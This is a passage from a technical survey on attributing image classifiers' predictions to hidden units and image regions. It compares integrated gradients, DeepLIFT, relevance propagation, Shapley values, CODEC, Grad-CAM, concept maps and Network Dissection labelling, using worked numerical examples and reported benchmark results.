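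The contributions also depend on the path. Suppose that as the image fades in, unit 1 rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path and unit 2 does the same in the second half. The ReLU stays off until unit 2 begins to rise, so unit 2 gets the whole score of 1 and unit 1 gets nothing. The total is still right, and both units still end at 1. In a real network, units respond to a brightening image at different rates, and nothing about the final image makes one order more correct than another. Melander and colleagues describe a variant that draws a straight line between the hidden activations at the start and end of the path, which would again give each unit 0.5. However, activations halfway along that line may not correspond to any image.

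The sum over steps only approximates the integral. With five equal steps and the gradient evaluated at the end of each, the two units get 0.6 each instead of 0.5. This kind of error is easy to check for by comparing the total with *y*(*x*) − *y*(*x*′). *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses integrated gradients with 50 to 300 steps to trace a concept's activation back to pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between 10 and 100 steps on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, though deeper networks may need more.

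They also tried DeepLIFT, which is faster. It compares the value at each step of the network with the value at that step for the baseline image, and multiplies by the change in output divided by the change in input instead of by a gradient. In the first example, the input to the ReLU rises by 2 (from −1 to 1) and its output rises by 1, so each unit gets half of its activation, or 0.5. DeepLIFT is complete in the same sense as conductance, but it can give different contributions for two networks that compute the same function in different ways.

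Shrikumar and colleagues compared the methods by resetting the 10% of neurons in a layer that differed most from the baseline and checking whether their contributions predicted the change in the score. The average error in the second convolutional layer was about 146 for DeepLIFT and 256 for integrated gradients, but the gap was much smaller in the first layer (422 and 458). DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and ten-step integrated gradients took 564, though the researchers say they could have made their implementation of integrated gradients faster. Multiplying the gradient by the difference from the baseline did about as well as integrated gradients, but they warn against relying on that method elsewhere because of saturation.

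Dhamdhere and colleagues ran a similar comparison on GoogLeNet, removing one filter at a time. The correlation with the resulting drop in the score was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They note that the test favours activation times gradient, because removing a single unit is much like taking a gradient. In the table at the start of this section, activation times gradient and unit removal agree in both examples, and neither divides the score among the units. The correlations are therefore good evidence against using activations alone, but weak evidence against conductance.

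### Influence averaged over many images

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, leave out the activation and average the gradient over a chosen distribution of images *P*:

*χ<sub>j</sub>* = average over images *x* drawn from *P* of ∂*y*/∂*h<sub>j</sub>* at *x*

The distribution can cover a single image, all the images of a class or a whole dataset. The method takes one forward and one backward pass per image. The quantity *y* can be a class score or the difference between two. In a comparison of "sports car" with "convertible" in VGG16, an older convolutional network, the most influential unit in one middle layer responded to the region with the car's hard top.

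The formula for influence follows from five requirements, which only the average gradient meets. In a linear model, the influence of an input must equal its coefficient. Influence may depend only on gradients at images that can occur in the distribution, and the influence over a mixture of distributions must be the same mixture of the separate influences. The last two requirements extend the measure to hidden units. A unit's influence must not depend on how the rest of the network is divided up, and a unit that exactly reproduces an input must have the same influence as that input.

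The list does not include completeness, and influences do not add up to the score. In the last hidden layer, a unit's influence is its weight (again divided by the number of positions), so the fireplace unit has a large influence on "living room" whether or not the photograph shows a fireplace. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that influence can even have the wrong sign. If a unit's activation is −1 and the score equals the activation, the score is −1 but the unit's influence is +1. Activations are never negative directly after a ReLU, so this example could not arise there, but influence still leaves out the size of the activation, which matters there too. In their GoogLeNet test, a version of influence averaged along the path from the baseline had a correlation of only 0.49 with the effect of removing filters.

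Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the score is to a unit, not how much of the score the unit contributed, and that completeness makes sense only for the second. They add that even in game theory, some accepted measures of a voter's power are not complete. They also argue that integrated gradients can depend on how a network behaves on images unlike any it will be given in practice, which is a fair criticism when those images are half-faded photographs.

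Both sides seem right about different tasks. Averaged influence suits questions about a whole class, and Leino and colleagues used it to find small groups of units that can recognise a class on their own. It does not suit explaining a single prediction unit by unit, because two images of the same class get the same list of influences.

### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, introduced by Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, needs neither a baseline image nor gradients. It starts with the class score at the output, which it calls relevance, and distributes it backwards one layer at a time. If unit *i* sends *z<sub>ij</sub>* = *h<sub>i</sub>w<sub>ij</sub>* to unit *j* in the next layer, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the total that unit *j* receives, then the relevance of unit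 *i* is

*R<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>j</sub> (*z<sub>ij</sub>* / *z<sub>j</sub>*) *R<sub>j</sub>*

One forward and one backward pass give the relevance of every unit. A channel's contribution is the sum of its relevance over all positions. Relevance is meant to be conserved, so that each layer's relevance adds up to the class score without subtracting a baseline.

Conservation alone does not determine how to share the relevance. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves relevance but assigns every input relevance of the same sign as the prediction, so evidence against a class would appear as evidence for it. They therefore define the method as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, not as a single algorithm.

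The choice of rule matters most when there are biases. The first example has a bias of −1, and four of the possible rules give these results:

| Rule | Each unit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Include the bias in *z<sub>j</sub>* | 1 | 2 |
| Leave the bias out of *z<sub>j</sub>* | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share relevance among positive inputs only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Give half to positive inputs and half to negative ones | 0.25 | 0.5 |

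With the first rule, the bias effectively receives −1. With the last, it receives 0.5 because it is the only negative input. All four rules conserve relevance if the bias is counted as a recipient, but the relevance they assign to units differs by a factor of up to four.

In a network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs, the first rule also reduces exactly to activation times gradient, because an active unit's output equals its input *z<sub>j</sub>* and the division cancels. The rule becomes unstable when *z<sub>j</sub>* is close to zero and *R<sub>j</sub>* is not. Bach and colleagues suggest adding a small constant to the denominator, which stabilises the rule but absorbs some of the relevance.

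Achtibat and colleagues adapted the method to single channels and called the result concept relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, the backward pass keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of all other channels to zero and continues. The total relevance that arrives further down is the channel's contribution. Their formula leaves the bias out of *z<sub>j</sub>*, so it gives 0.5 to each unit in the example.

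The same procedure can split a unit's contribution among the units below it. Achtibat and colleagues examined a channel they labelled "animal on branch" for a picture that VGG16 classified as a bee-eater, a type of bird. The channel's relevance came partly from lower channels for horizontal wood and knobbly brown surfaces, and partly from channels for colourful feathers and threads. Last-layer contributions cannot provide this detail. The labels are the researchers' own interpretation of sample images.

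A high relevance score on one input may also be a coincidence. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) addresses this for a network that predicts the activity of DNA sequences. It arranges the units of a layer in a tree, with similar units close together, and tests whether each group's relevance scores carry information about the measured activity that the rest of the layer lacks. It tests the smaller groups within a group only if the whole group passes, which limits the chance of any false finding. It also subtracts each unit's average score over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues do in their comparison, so that support common to every class does not count. The test covers a population of inputs, so it can show that a unit is worth examining but not how much it contributed to one prediction.

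### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a reward among players who earned it together. Add the units one at a time in some order, credit each with the change in the score when it arrives, and average over all possible orders. In the first example, whichever unit comes first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each gets 0.5 on average. For a set *N* of *n* units, with *V*(*S*) the score when only the units in *S* are present, the formula is

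*φ<sub>j</sub>* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>S</sub> [*V*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *V*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain unit *j*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets of the same size as *S*. The values add up to *V*(*N*) − *V*(∅), the score with all units present minus the score with none.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete, but they can disagree. In the first example, the score is 2 when *h*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *h*<sub>2</sub> is 1. Shapley values divide it into 1.5 and 0.5, whereas integrated gradients along a straight line give about 1.33 and 0.67. The results differ because Shapley values are computed by switching whole units on and off, while integrated gradients raise all the units gradually.

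Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, justify the formula by fairness. A unit that never changes the outcome gets zero, two interchangeable units get equal amounts, and a unit's value for the sum of two measures is the sum of its values for each. No other complete division has these properties. Neuron Shapley divides one total among all the filters in the network, so it also accounts for interactions between units in different layers. Conductance instead divides the whole score difference again in each layer.

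The number of subsets doubles with every unit, so exact calculation is impossible for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier that Ghorbani and Zou study. They instead sample random orders of the filters, skip the parts of each order in which too few filters remain for the network to work, and stop sampling a filter once it is clearly inside or outside the top 100. On a smaller network, stopping early in this way reduced the number of samples from about 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

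The Shapley values here usually divide a network's accuracy over many images, or its accuracy on one class, rather than the class score of one image. Fixing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values at their average output lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and fixing twenty lowered it to 8%, while fixing twenty random filters made no difference. Matching the effect of the top 30 filters took about twice as many filters when they were ranked by conductance. This result favours Shapley values for finding the filters that keep a network accurate, but it is little evidence about which method better divides one image's score.

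Ghorbani and Zou state that the values add up to *V*(*N*), which is true only if *V*(∅) is zero. With every filter fixed at its average, a network gives the same answer to every image. On ImageNet that answer is right about once in a thousand, so *V*(∅) is small enough that it hardly matters. But they also study a classifier that labels faces as male or female. Its test set is split roughly 40 to 60 between the classes, so a constant answer is right about 40% or 60% of the time, and the filters' values add up to only about half of the classifier's 98% accuracy. Another weakness is that most of the subsets in the formula put the network in states that never occur in normal use, so the values depend partly on how it behaves in those states.

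*HINT* (Wang, Lee and Qi) also uses Shapley values for units, but to identify which units carry information about a concept such as "mammal". It trains a separate linear classifier to recognise the concept from a layer's activations, then measures how much each unit changes the classifier's output when added to random groups of other units. It takes absolute values before averaging over positions, so a unit that raises the output by 0.3 at one position and lowers it by 0.3 at another scores 0.3 instead of 0. The scores have no sign and do not add up to a class score. One unit in VGG19 scored highly for "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", but the network may not use the information in a high-scoring unit for the prediction in question.

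### CODEC

Melander and colleagues apply integrated gradients to the layers of a large network and look for units that tend to contribute together. They call the method CODEC, for contribution decomposition. They mainly study ResNet-50, which has 16 residual blocks, and divide the score of whichever class the network ranks highest. For each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, they fade the image in over ten steps, calculate the contribution of every unit at every position, and add up the contributions in each channel. This gives each layer a table with one row per channel and one column per image.

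Computing the contributions for all 16 blocks took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, or about 0.29 seconds per image. A variant of activation times gradient took 1.3 hours. Ten steps therefore took about three times as long as one gradient, which is a small increase for a method that satisfies completeness.

These contributions were sparser than activations, and the difference grew towards the output. This does not seem to depend on explaining one class alone. Melander and colleagues also split the top class's score minus the runner-up's, which avoids the ambiguity in single class scores, and the contributions were about as sparse.

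To see how contributions at different positions cancel out, they also added up each channel's positive and negative contributions separately. In early layers, channels with large positive totals also tended to have large negative ones, but this correlation weakened steadily with depth. A channel with totals of +3.0 and −2.8 has the same net contribution as one with +0.2 and 0, although its positive and negative effects on the score are far larger. Net contributions are therefore more likely to be misleading in early layers, where a channel near the bottom of the ranking may strongly support the class in one part of the image and oppose it in another.

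Melander and colleagues suggest that early features such as edges and textures are strongly correlated across neighbouring positions, and that channels add to the class score in some places and subtract from it in others to remove the shared signal, as cells in the retina do. They offer this as one possible explanation and do not test it.

The contributions also varied more between classes in deeper layers. Melander and colleagues averaged the contributions over the images of each class, then counted how many independent patterns of channels they needed to capture 95% of the variation between classes. This number rose with depth and was higher for contributions than for activations. So although each image depends on fewer channels in later layers, the classes together depend on a wider range of channel combinations.

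### Groups of units that contribute together

To find these combinations, Melander and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on each layer's table. The autoencoder learns a dictionary of patterns, which they call modes, and each mode assigns an amount to every channel. For each image, the encoder turns the channel contributions into one loading per mode and sets small loadings to zero. The decoder multiplies each mode by its loading and adds up the results. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original contributions.

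For example, a layer with three channels might have two modes, (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3). If the channels' contributions for an image are 1.9, 2.1 and 2.9, they are close to the sum of the modes, (2, 2, 3), so a loading of 1 on each mode approximately describes them. The actual dictionaries have three times as many modes as the layer has channels. A sigmoid keeps the loadings between 0 and 1, and the usual cutoff is 0.9, so each mode is in effect either present or absent.

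The modes capture about 85% of the variation in the contributions (an average R² of 0.85 across layers). Because the reconstruction is approximate, a list of modes is not complete in the way that the original contributions are. The same procedure applied to activations gives an average R² of 0.84, so the fit alone is no reason to prefer contributions.

Melander and colleagues find a clearer difference when they compare each mode's loadings with the image labels, which the autoencoder never sees. Especially in intermediate layers, modes of contributions match individual classes better than modes of activations or single channels do. Some of this advantage is probably built in. Each image's contributions are to the score of its predicted class, so the gradients used to compute them already include information about the prediction in the autoencoder's input. The effect of removing channels is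 better evidence that the modes matter. Removing the channels in a contribution mode impairs recognition of the matching class more selectively than removing those in an activation mode. Melander and colleagues also trace the modes back to regions of the image.

Changing the random seed or the strength of the sparsity penalty made little difference to the modes, but the dictionary had to have more entries than there were channels, and a small encoder made the reconstruction worse. Training takes three to seven minutes per layer, so most of the computing time goes to calculating the contributions.

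Melander and colleagues acknowledge that some of their analyses covered only some blocks of ResNet-50, and that for large language models they have measured only how long contributions take to calculate. They also applied the method to a vision transformer, a non-convolutional image classifier, where removing the channels in a mode had weaker effects. Contributions from parts of the transformer's blocks were incomplete because information could bypass those parts.

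The modes use only positive contributions, which is a more important limit for explaining single predictions. Melander and colleagues leave the negative ones to future work. A mode can therefore show which units raised a score together, but not which units lowered it. An image with strong evidence against its predicted class can have the same modes as an image with no such evidence.

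## Where in the image a contribution comes from

The decision layer receives only the average of each feature map, so its arithmetic ignores where a unit was active. The feature map itself still holds the location. Write *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) for the activation of unit *k* at one position and *N* for the number of positions. The unit's contribution to class *c* is then

*w<sub>k,c</sub>* *a<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k,c</sub>* · (1/*N*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>x,y</sub> *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

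One can average the map and then multiply by the weight, or multiply at every position and then average, and the result is the same. A unit's contribution is therefore the average of its contribution map, which is its feature map times its weight. Here are two units with maps of 2 by 2 positions and a weight of 1.5 each (semicolons separate the rows of a map):

| | Feature map | Average | Contribution | Contribution map |
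|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (8, 0; 0, 0) | 2 | 3 | (12, 0; 0, 0) |
| Unit 2 | (2, 2; 2, 2) | 2 | 3 | (3, 3; 3, 3) |
| Both | | | 6 | (15, 3; 3, 3) |

The units contribute equally, but unit 1's contribution comes entirely from the top left and unit 2's comes from everywhere. The last row is the class activation map, the sum of all the units' contribution maps:

*M<sub>c</sub>*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w<sub>k,c</sub>* *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*, *y*)

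The map's average is the class score without the bias, which is left out because it has no position in the image. Each class has a different map. In a picture of a domed building from Zhou and colleagues, the "dome" map is bright over the round upper part, while the "palace" map is bright over the flat lower part.

Adding the units' contribution maps together can hide conflicting evidence. Suppose a third unit has the same feature map as unit 1 but a weight of −1.5. Its contribution map is (−12, 0; 0, 0), and the class activation map becomes 3 at every position. The separate contribution maps show strong evidence both for and against the class in the top left, but the class activation map is flat.

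The class activation map has the same ambiguity as the class score. Adding the same number to a unit's weight for every class adds the same pattern to every class's map. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes this pattern and shows where in the image the difference between their scores comes from.

### Active positions, contributing positions and pixels

A heatmap for a unit may show where the unit is active, where its contribution arises, or which pixels made it active. For a single unit in the last hidden layer, the first two maps differ only by a constant factor, because the unit's weight for the class is the same at every position. If that weight is negative, the brightest patch of the feature map is where the unit lowers the class score most.

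In earlier layers, a unit's contribution map can also differ in shape from its activation map, because the gradient replaces the weight and varies with position. Suppose a unit has activations of 4 and 1 at two positions, where the gradients are 0.5 and −0.4. Multiplying activation by gradient gives contributions of 2.0 and −0.4, so the unit supports the class only at the first position, although it is active at both.

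Finding the pixels behind a contribution is harder, because the activation at one position depends on all the pixels in its receptive field, the part of the image that can affect it through the layers below. Every layer with filters wider than one position enlarges the receptive field. In ResNet-18, the receptive field of a position in the last feature maps is 435 pixels wide, while the image is only 224 pixels wide. As a result, 36 of the 49 positions can respond to every pixel in the image, and the other 13 miss only a thin strip at its edge.

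Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field usually have more influence on its activation, because more paths through the network connect them to the unit. Pixels farther out can still contribute. For example, a unit that seems to detect boats may be active over a hull partly because of the surrounding water, even though its feature map highlights the hull and not the water.

### Enlarging a small map

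Software lays a 7 by 7 map over a 224 by 224 pixel image by stretching each value over a square of 32 by 32 pixels. It usually interpolates between values, so the heatmap shows 4 halfway between a position with the value 8 and one with the value 0, even though the network never computed that 4. A bird's eye ten pixels wide gets a highlight at least three times its width. The highlight's smooth outline comes from the interpolation and is not evidence of the shape of what the unit detected.

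The overlay can also be off-centre. In ResNet-18, the receptive fields are centred on pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, but the enlarged squares are centred about 16 pixels further right and down.

Finer maps seem to help locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet so that its final maps had 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, added a new convolutional layer and retrained the network. They tested whether its maps could locate objects in ImageNet pictures. For each of the network's top five classes, they kept the area where the map exceeded 20% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. An image counted as an error if none of the five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. The error rate was 49.3% for the original network and 43.0% for the one with finer maps, even though the second was slightly worse at classification.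 Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to resolution, which is plausible, but the networks also differ in their layers.

If a network pools by taking the maximum, a unit's whole contribution comes from its single most active position. With maximum pooling, the error was 45.3%. Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that average pooling rewards a network for responding to every distinctive part of an object, while maximum pooling rewards it for finding just one.

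Boxes around objects are an imperfect test of a contribution map, because the network may use only part of an object. For a picture of a hen, the class activation map highlighted the head. If the network used only the head, the map was right, but a box around the head would probably count as an error. On photographs of 200 bird species, 41% of the boxes drawn from the maps overlapped the true box by at least half, compared with 5.5% by chance. The maps therefore carry information about location, and the maps behind the other 59% of boxes may still correctly show what the network used.

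### Grad-CAM and thresholded regions

Grad-CAM extends class activation maps to networks that do not end in average pooling. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a chosen layer, then averages the gradients over each unit's feature map to get one weight per unit. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds up the results, and replaces negative values in the sum with zero.

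In the last hidden layer of a network with average pooling, the gradient is *w<sub>k,c</sub>* / *N* at every position, so averaging it changes nothing. Grad-CAM then gives the class activation map divided by *N*, without its negative parts. In earlier layers, the averaging discards information. In the example with activations of 4 and 1, the average gradient is 0.05, so the unit adds 0.2 and 0.05 to the map. The second position lowered the score but seems to support the class, and the total has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.25. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient before adding up would avoid both errors. The problem is probably worst in early layers, where the CODEC results showed that channels with large positive contributions also tend to have large negative ones.

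Some explanations show a region instead of a heatmap. For each important unit, Sun and colleagues show the corresponding part of the image, with the unit's name and contribution share printed above. Their main paper does not give the cutoff for these regions. If a region consists of the positions where a unit's activation exceeds some cutoff, it is the same for every class and only the printed share differs, because drawing the region does not involve the weight.

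The region may also leave out much of the contribution. If a unit's activations are 8, 3, 3 and 2 and the cutoff is half the maximum, the region contains only the first position, which supplies half of the contribution. If the unit's share of the class score, printed above the region, is 40%, then 20% of the score came from inside the region and 20% from outside.

### Tracing a unit back to pixels

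Concept relevance propagation, which splits one unit's relevance among the units below it, can continue down to the pixels. Suppose the boat unit has 6.0 of relevance, all at one position over the hull. If its input there consists of 1.0 from features of the hull and 3.0 from features of the water, the hull gets 1.5 and the water gets 4.5. The unit's contribution map would place all of it on the hull. As with the contributions of units, the division depends on the propagation rule and on how the rule treats biases. (In B-cos networks, which have no biases, a trace from the class score to the pixels is exact.)

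Melander and colleagues use gradients instead. To see which pixels matter to a group *S* of channels that CODEC has found, they follow the gradient from the output to the pixels only along paths that pass through those channels:

*A<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>k in S</sub> Σ<sub>p</sub> (∂*y*/∂*h<sub>k,p</sub>*) (∂*h<sub>k,p</sub>*/∂*x<sub>i</sub>*)

Here *h<sub>k,p</sub>* is the activation of channel *k* at position *p*, and *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value of pixel *i*. The first factor is the effect of the channel on the output, and the second is the effect of the pixel on the channel. Multiplying *A<sub>i</sub>* by *x<sub>i</sub>* gives the pixel's value on the map. If *S* includes every channel of a layer that all information passes through, the result is the ordinary map of pixel value times gradient. Splitting that layer's channels into separate groups therefore gives maps that add up to the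 ordinary map.

Two groups in a middle layer of ResNet-50 were strongly associated with "violin". Their maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in pictures of other classes. Because the maps extend down to the pixels, using them doesn't require enlarging them or assuming that evidence lies directly beneath an active unit.

In these maps, a pixel with an input value of zero gets no credit, however strongly the unit depends on it. The maps also do not add up to the integrated-gradients contributions that Melander and colleagues use to find the groups. They derive a version that does add up, but use the simpler one because it takes less computing.

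Melander and colleagues simplify the maps further for the finished pictures. They keep only positive values, smooth the map, scale it to run from 0 to 1, multiply it by 7 and cut it off at 1, so every pixel above a seventh of the maximum appears at full brightness. They support the maps with example images rather than a localisation score, so it is unclear how often the maps highlight the right pixels.

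### How well concept maps match labelled regions

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested localisation in concept bottleneck models, which first predict which named concepts an image contains and then compute the class from those predictions alone. The researchers trained six such models, all based on ResNet-50, on CUB (the bird photographs), PartImageNet and Pascal-Part, three datasets with outlined parts.

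Their main measure of localisation is the energy pointing game. It takes a heatmap for a concept, discards the negative values and calculates what fraction of the remaining total falls inside the concept's labelled region:

score = (positive values inside the region) / (all positive values)

A score of 1 means that the whole highlight is inside the region. Alshami and colleagues made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, pixel value times gradient, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies an enlarged Grad-CAM map by a detailed map of gradients at the pixels. The table gives the range of average scores for the six models. The accuracy column leaves out the model MCBM, which predicted concepts less accurately on CUB (72%) and Pascal-Part (77%).

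| Dataset | Concept accuracy | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Pixel value times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 95–96% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.53–0.68 | 0.22–0.29 |
| PartImageNet | 98–99% | 0.11–0.17 | 0.20–0.23 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Pascal-Part | 96–97% | 0.06–0.07 | 0.08–0.10 | 0.05–0.06 |

On Pascal-Part, models that predicted a concept correctly at least 96% of the time had over 90% of their heatmap's highlight outside the labelled part. So a correct concept prediction does not guarantee that the heatmap falls on the concept.

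The low scores are hard to interpret, partly because the score does not correct for the size of the part. A heatmap that is equally bright everywhere scores 0.06 if the part covers 6% of the image, so datasets with small parts will have low scores for that reason alone. Coarse maps also can't score high on small parts. If a part measures 16 by 16 pixels and Grad-CAM highlights only the 32-by-32 square that contains it, the score is just 0.25. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail and scores higher on all three datasets, which suggests that resolution is part of the problem. But pixel value times gradient has full resolution and scores lowest on average, so resolution can't be the whole problem.

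Another of their tests replaces heatmaps with synthetic bird pictures in which one attribute has been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases and still predicted the old one in 39% to 50%. CUB may contribute to this because it gives every picture of a species the same concept labels, even when the part in question is hidden. A model can then do well by recognising the species and predicting its usual attributes. These results are stronger evidence than the heatmap scores that the models' predictions often do not depend on the concept itself, though the test covers only birds.

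The choice of heatmap also changed which model seemed best. MCBM had the lowest score on Pascal-Part with Grad-CAM and the highest with pixel value times gradient. The rank correlation between these two methods was −0.37 on Pascal-Part, −0.03 on CUB and 0.54 on PartImageNet. Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM agreed better (0.94, 0.54 and 0.77), as expected, since Grad-CAM is a factor in Guided Grad-CAM. The negative correlations may be due to chance, because there were only six models and some of their scores differed by only a few thousandths. Even so, a claim that one model localises concepts better than another needs support from more than one kind of heatmap.

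These results give little reason to assume that a correctly named unit is active in the right place. They do not measure how well unit maps work, however, because these models learned their concepts from labels, whereas the units of an ordinary classifier are named only after training.

### Maps for whole concepts

A concept direction is a weighted combination of units, so adding up their feature maps with those weights gives a map for the concept. (*Interpretable Basis Decomposition* draws its concept heatmaps on this principle.) Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, automate the procedure and combine it with relevance propagation:

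1. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model outlines them in pictures. ConEx keeps attributes that appear often enough and cover enough of the object, which leaves 3,602 for ImageNet.
2. For each attribute, the concept direction is the average activation of 100 outlined segments that show it minus the average of 100 segments that show other attributes.
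3. On a new image, the feature maps weighted by this direction show where the concept is present. ConEx multiplies this map, position by position, by the relevance of the same channels to the class.
4. ConEx blanks out the concept's region and measures how far the probability of the class falls. The relative fall is the concept's weight in the final heatmap, which adds up the maps of all the class's concepts.

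Elisha and colleagues tested the final heatmaps by removing or adding pixels in order of importance and tracking the network's output. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion, where higher is better, and 8.5 for deletion, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7, and IIA, the best rival method, scored 58.0 and 9.5.

Most of the improvement over Grad-CAM seems to come from the concept maps and their weights, because adding these to Grad-CAM alone raised its insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7. However, ConEx weights concepts by blanking out regions and measuring the drop in probability, much as the deletion test does, so some of its lead probably comes from that similarity. ConEx also scored higher than Grad-CAM, 0.64 to 0.56, on whether explanations include only parts that matter in FunnyBirds, a benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts.

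These tests concern which regions or parts affect the prediction, so a heatmap can do well on them even if its map for "yellow beak" spreads over the whole head. The concept maps also no longer add up to the class score because of the multiplication in the third step. They are better for showing where a concept and the relevant evidence overlap than for dividing the score among concepts.

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds location into its concepts. It uses a vision-transformer version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The transformer divides the image into small patches, and a sparse autoencoder describes each patch with about 12 of 8,192 learned concepts. A concept's activations across the patches form its map. A linear classifier on the pooled concept activations reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for one on CLIP's original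 features. When the pooling is an average, the identity at the start of this section gives each patch's exact part of a concept's contribution.

To measure localisation, Wittenmayer and colleagues compared the region where a concept is active with human-labelled parts. They divided the overlap by the total area the two cover and kept the best score. These scores averaged 44.3% on PartImageNet and 44.5% on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of labelled everyday scenes. This is better than the two other methods they tested, but the measure is generous because a concept can match any labelled part, even if its name refers to another.

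A transformer's attention layers let every patch draw on the whole image, so an active patch also does not identify the pixels responsible. CFM smooths the features before extracting concepts so that similar-looking patches get similar features. This probably makes the maps follow the outlines of objects more closely, whether or not CLIP used the whole object. CBM-Bench (Alshami et al.), which shares two authors with CFM, compared the regions that each concept highlights in different images. On average, these regions had little in common for any of the five models with learned concepts, including CFM, especially on the two datasets with small parts. There, some of CFM's concepts had much more consistent maps than others.

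## Concept labels for units and concept directions in place of units

A list of contributions such as "unit 212: 2.0, unit 87: 1.2" explains little until the units have concept labels, such as "sofa" and "table". These labels can be wrong even when every contribution is exact.

### How Network Dissection names a unit

Network Dissection compares a unit's feature maps with pictures in which people have outlined and named the contents. Its collection of pictures, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts in about 63,000 images, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. The procedure has four steps:

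1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Choose a cutoff that only a small fraction of the unit's activations exceed, such as the highest 0.5%. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the area above the cutoff as active.
3. For each concept, take the area that is both active and labelled with the concept, and divide it by the area that is either, counting all images together.
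4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest ratio.

The ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU. With *A* for the active area and *L* for the labelled area, it is

IoU = |*A* ∩ *L*| / |*A* ∪ *L*|

Suppose a unit's active area is 1,000 pixels. The label "table" covers 1,500 pixels, 500 of them active, so its IoU is 500/2,000 = 0.25. The label "desk" covers 400 pixels, 300 of them active, so its IoU is 300/1,100 = 0.27. The unit gets the label "desk", although half of its active area lies on tables and only 30% on desks.

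Every unit has a best-matching concept, however poor the match, so researchers also set a minimum IoU. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses 0.04. If the active and labelled areas are equally large, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of the active area shows the concept. With this threshold, 414 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognise places received a label, but only 204 of the labels were different. When a channel was active at a position, its concept was present there 69% of the time on average. However, the channels were active at only 20% of the positions that showed their concept.

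Some of the low scores are due to the cutoff. If a unit is active at 0.5% of positions and a concept covers 5% of all positions, the IoU between them cannot exceed 0.1, even if every active position shows the concept. Positions below the cutoff still count towards the pooled activation, so much of a unit's contribution to the class score for an ordinary image can come from activations that were not used to choose its label.

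In one network trained to use few units per class, a unit named "laundromat" was among the top three for the class "airplane cabin". Its IoU was 0.19, well above the minimum. At that score, about a third of the unit's active area would lie in laundromats if the active and labelled areas were equally large, and 79% would if the unit covered only a fifth of the labelled area. In either case, the name doesn't explain what the unit responded to in an airplane cabin. It may have been something that both places have, such as rows of rounded windows, but checking that would require looking at the pictures.

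### Sanity checks on label scores

Oikarinen and colleagues examined IoU and 17 other ways of scoring a label. They begin with a unit that is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The right label is "pet":

| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
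| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

People who name a unit by looking only at the images that activate it most are relying on the first column, which cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". The second column cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", so only IoU identifies the right label.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two kinds of error into general tests. The missing labels test deletes a random half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds labels to random inputs until their number roughly doubles, which makes the concept too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases. They required this for more than 90% of units, both in real vision and language networks and in simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

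Five of the 18 measures passed: IoU, the closely related F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Scoring a label only on the images that most activate the unit failed completely, because the score never fell when extra labels appeared. Accuracy and several other measures failed mainly because concepts are rare. If a unit is active on 1% of images and a concept appears in 1%, the two agree on nearly all images even when the label is wrong.

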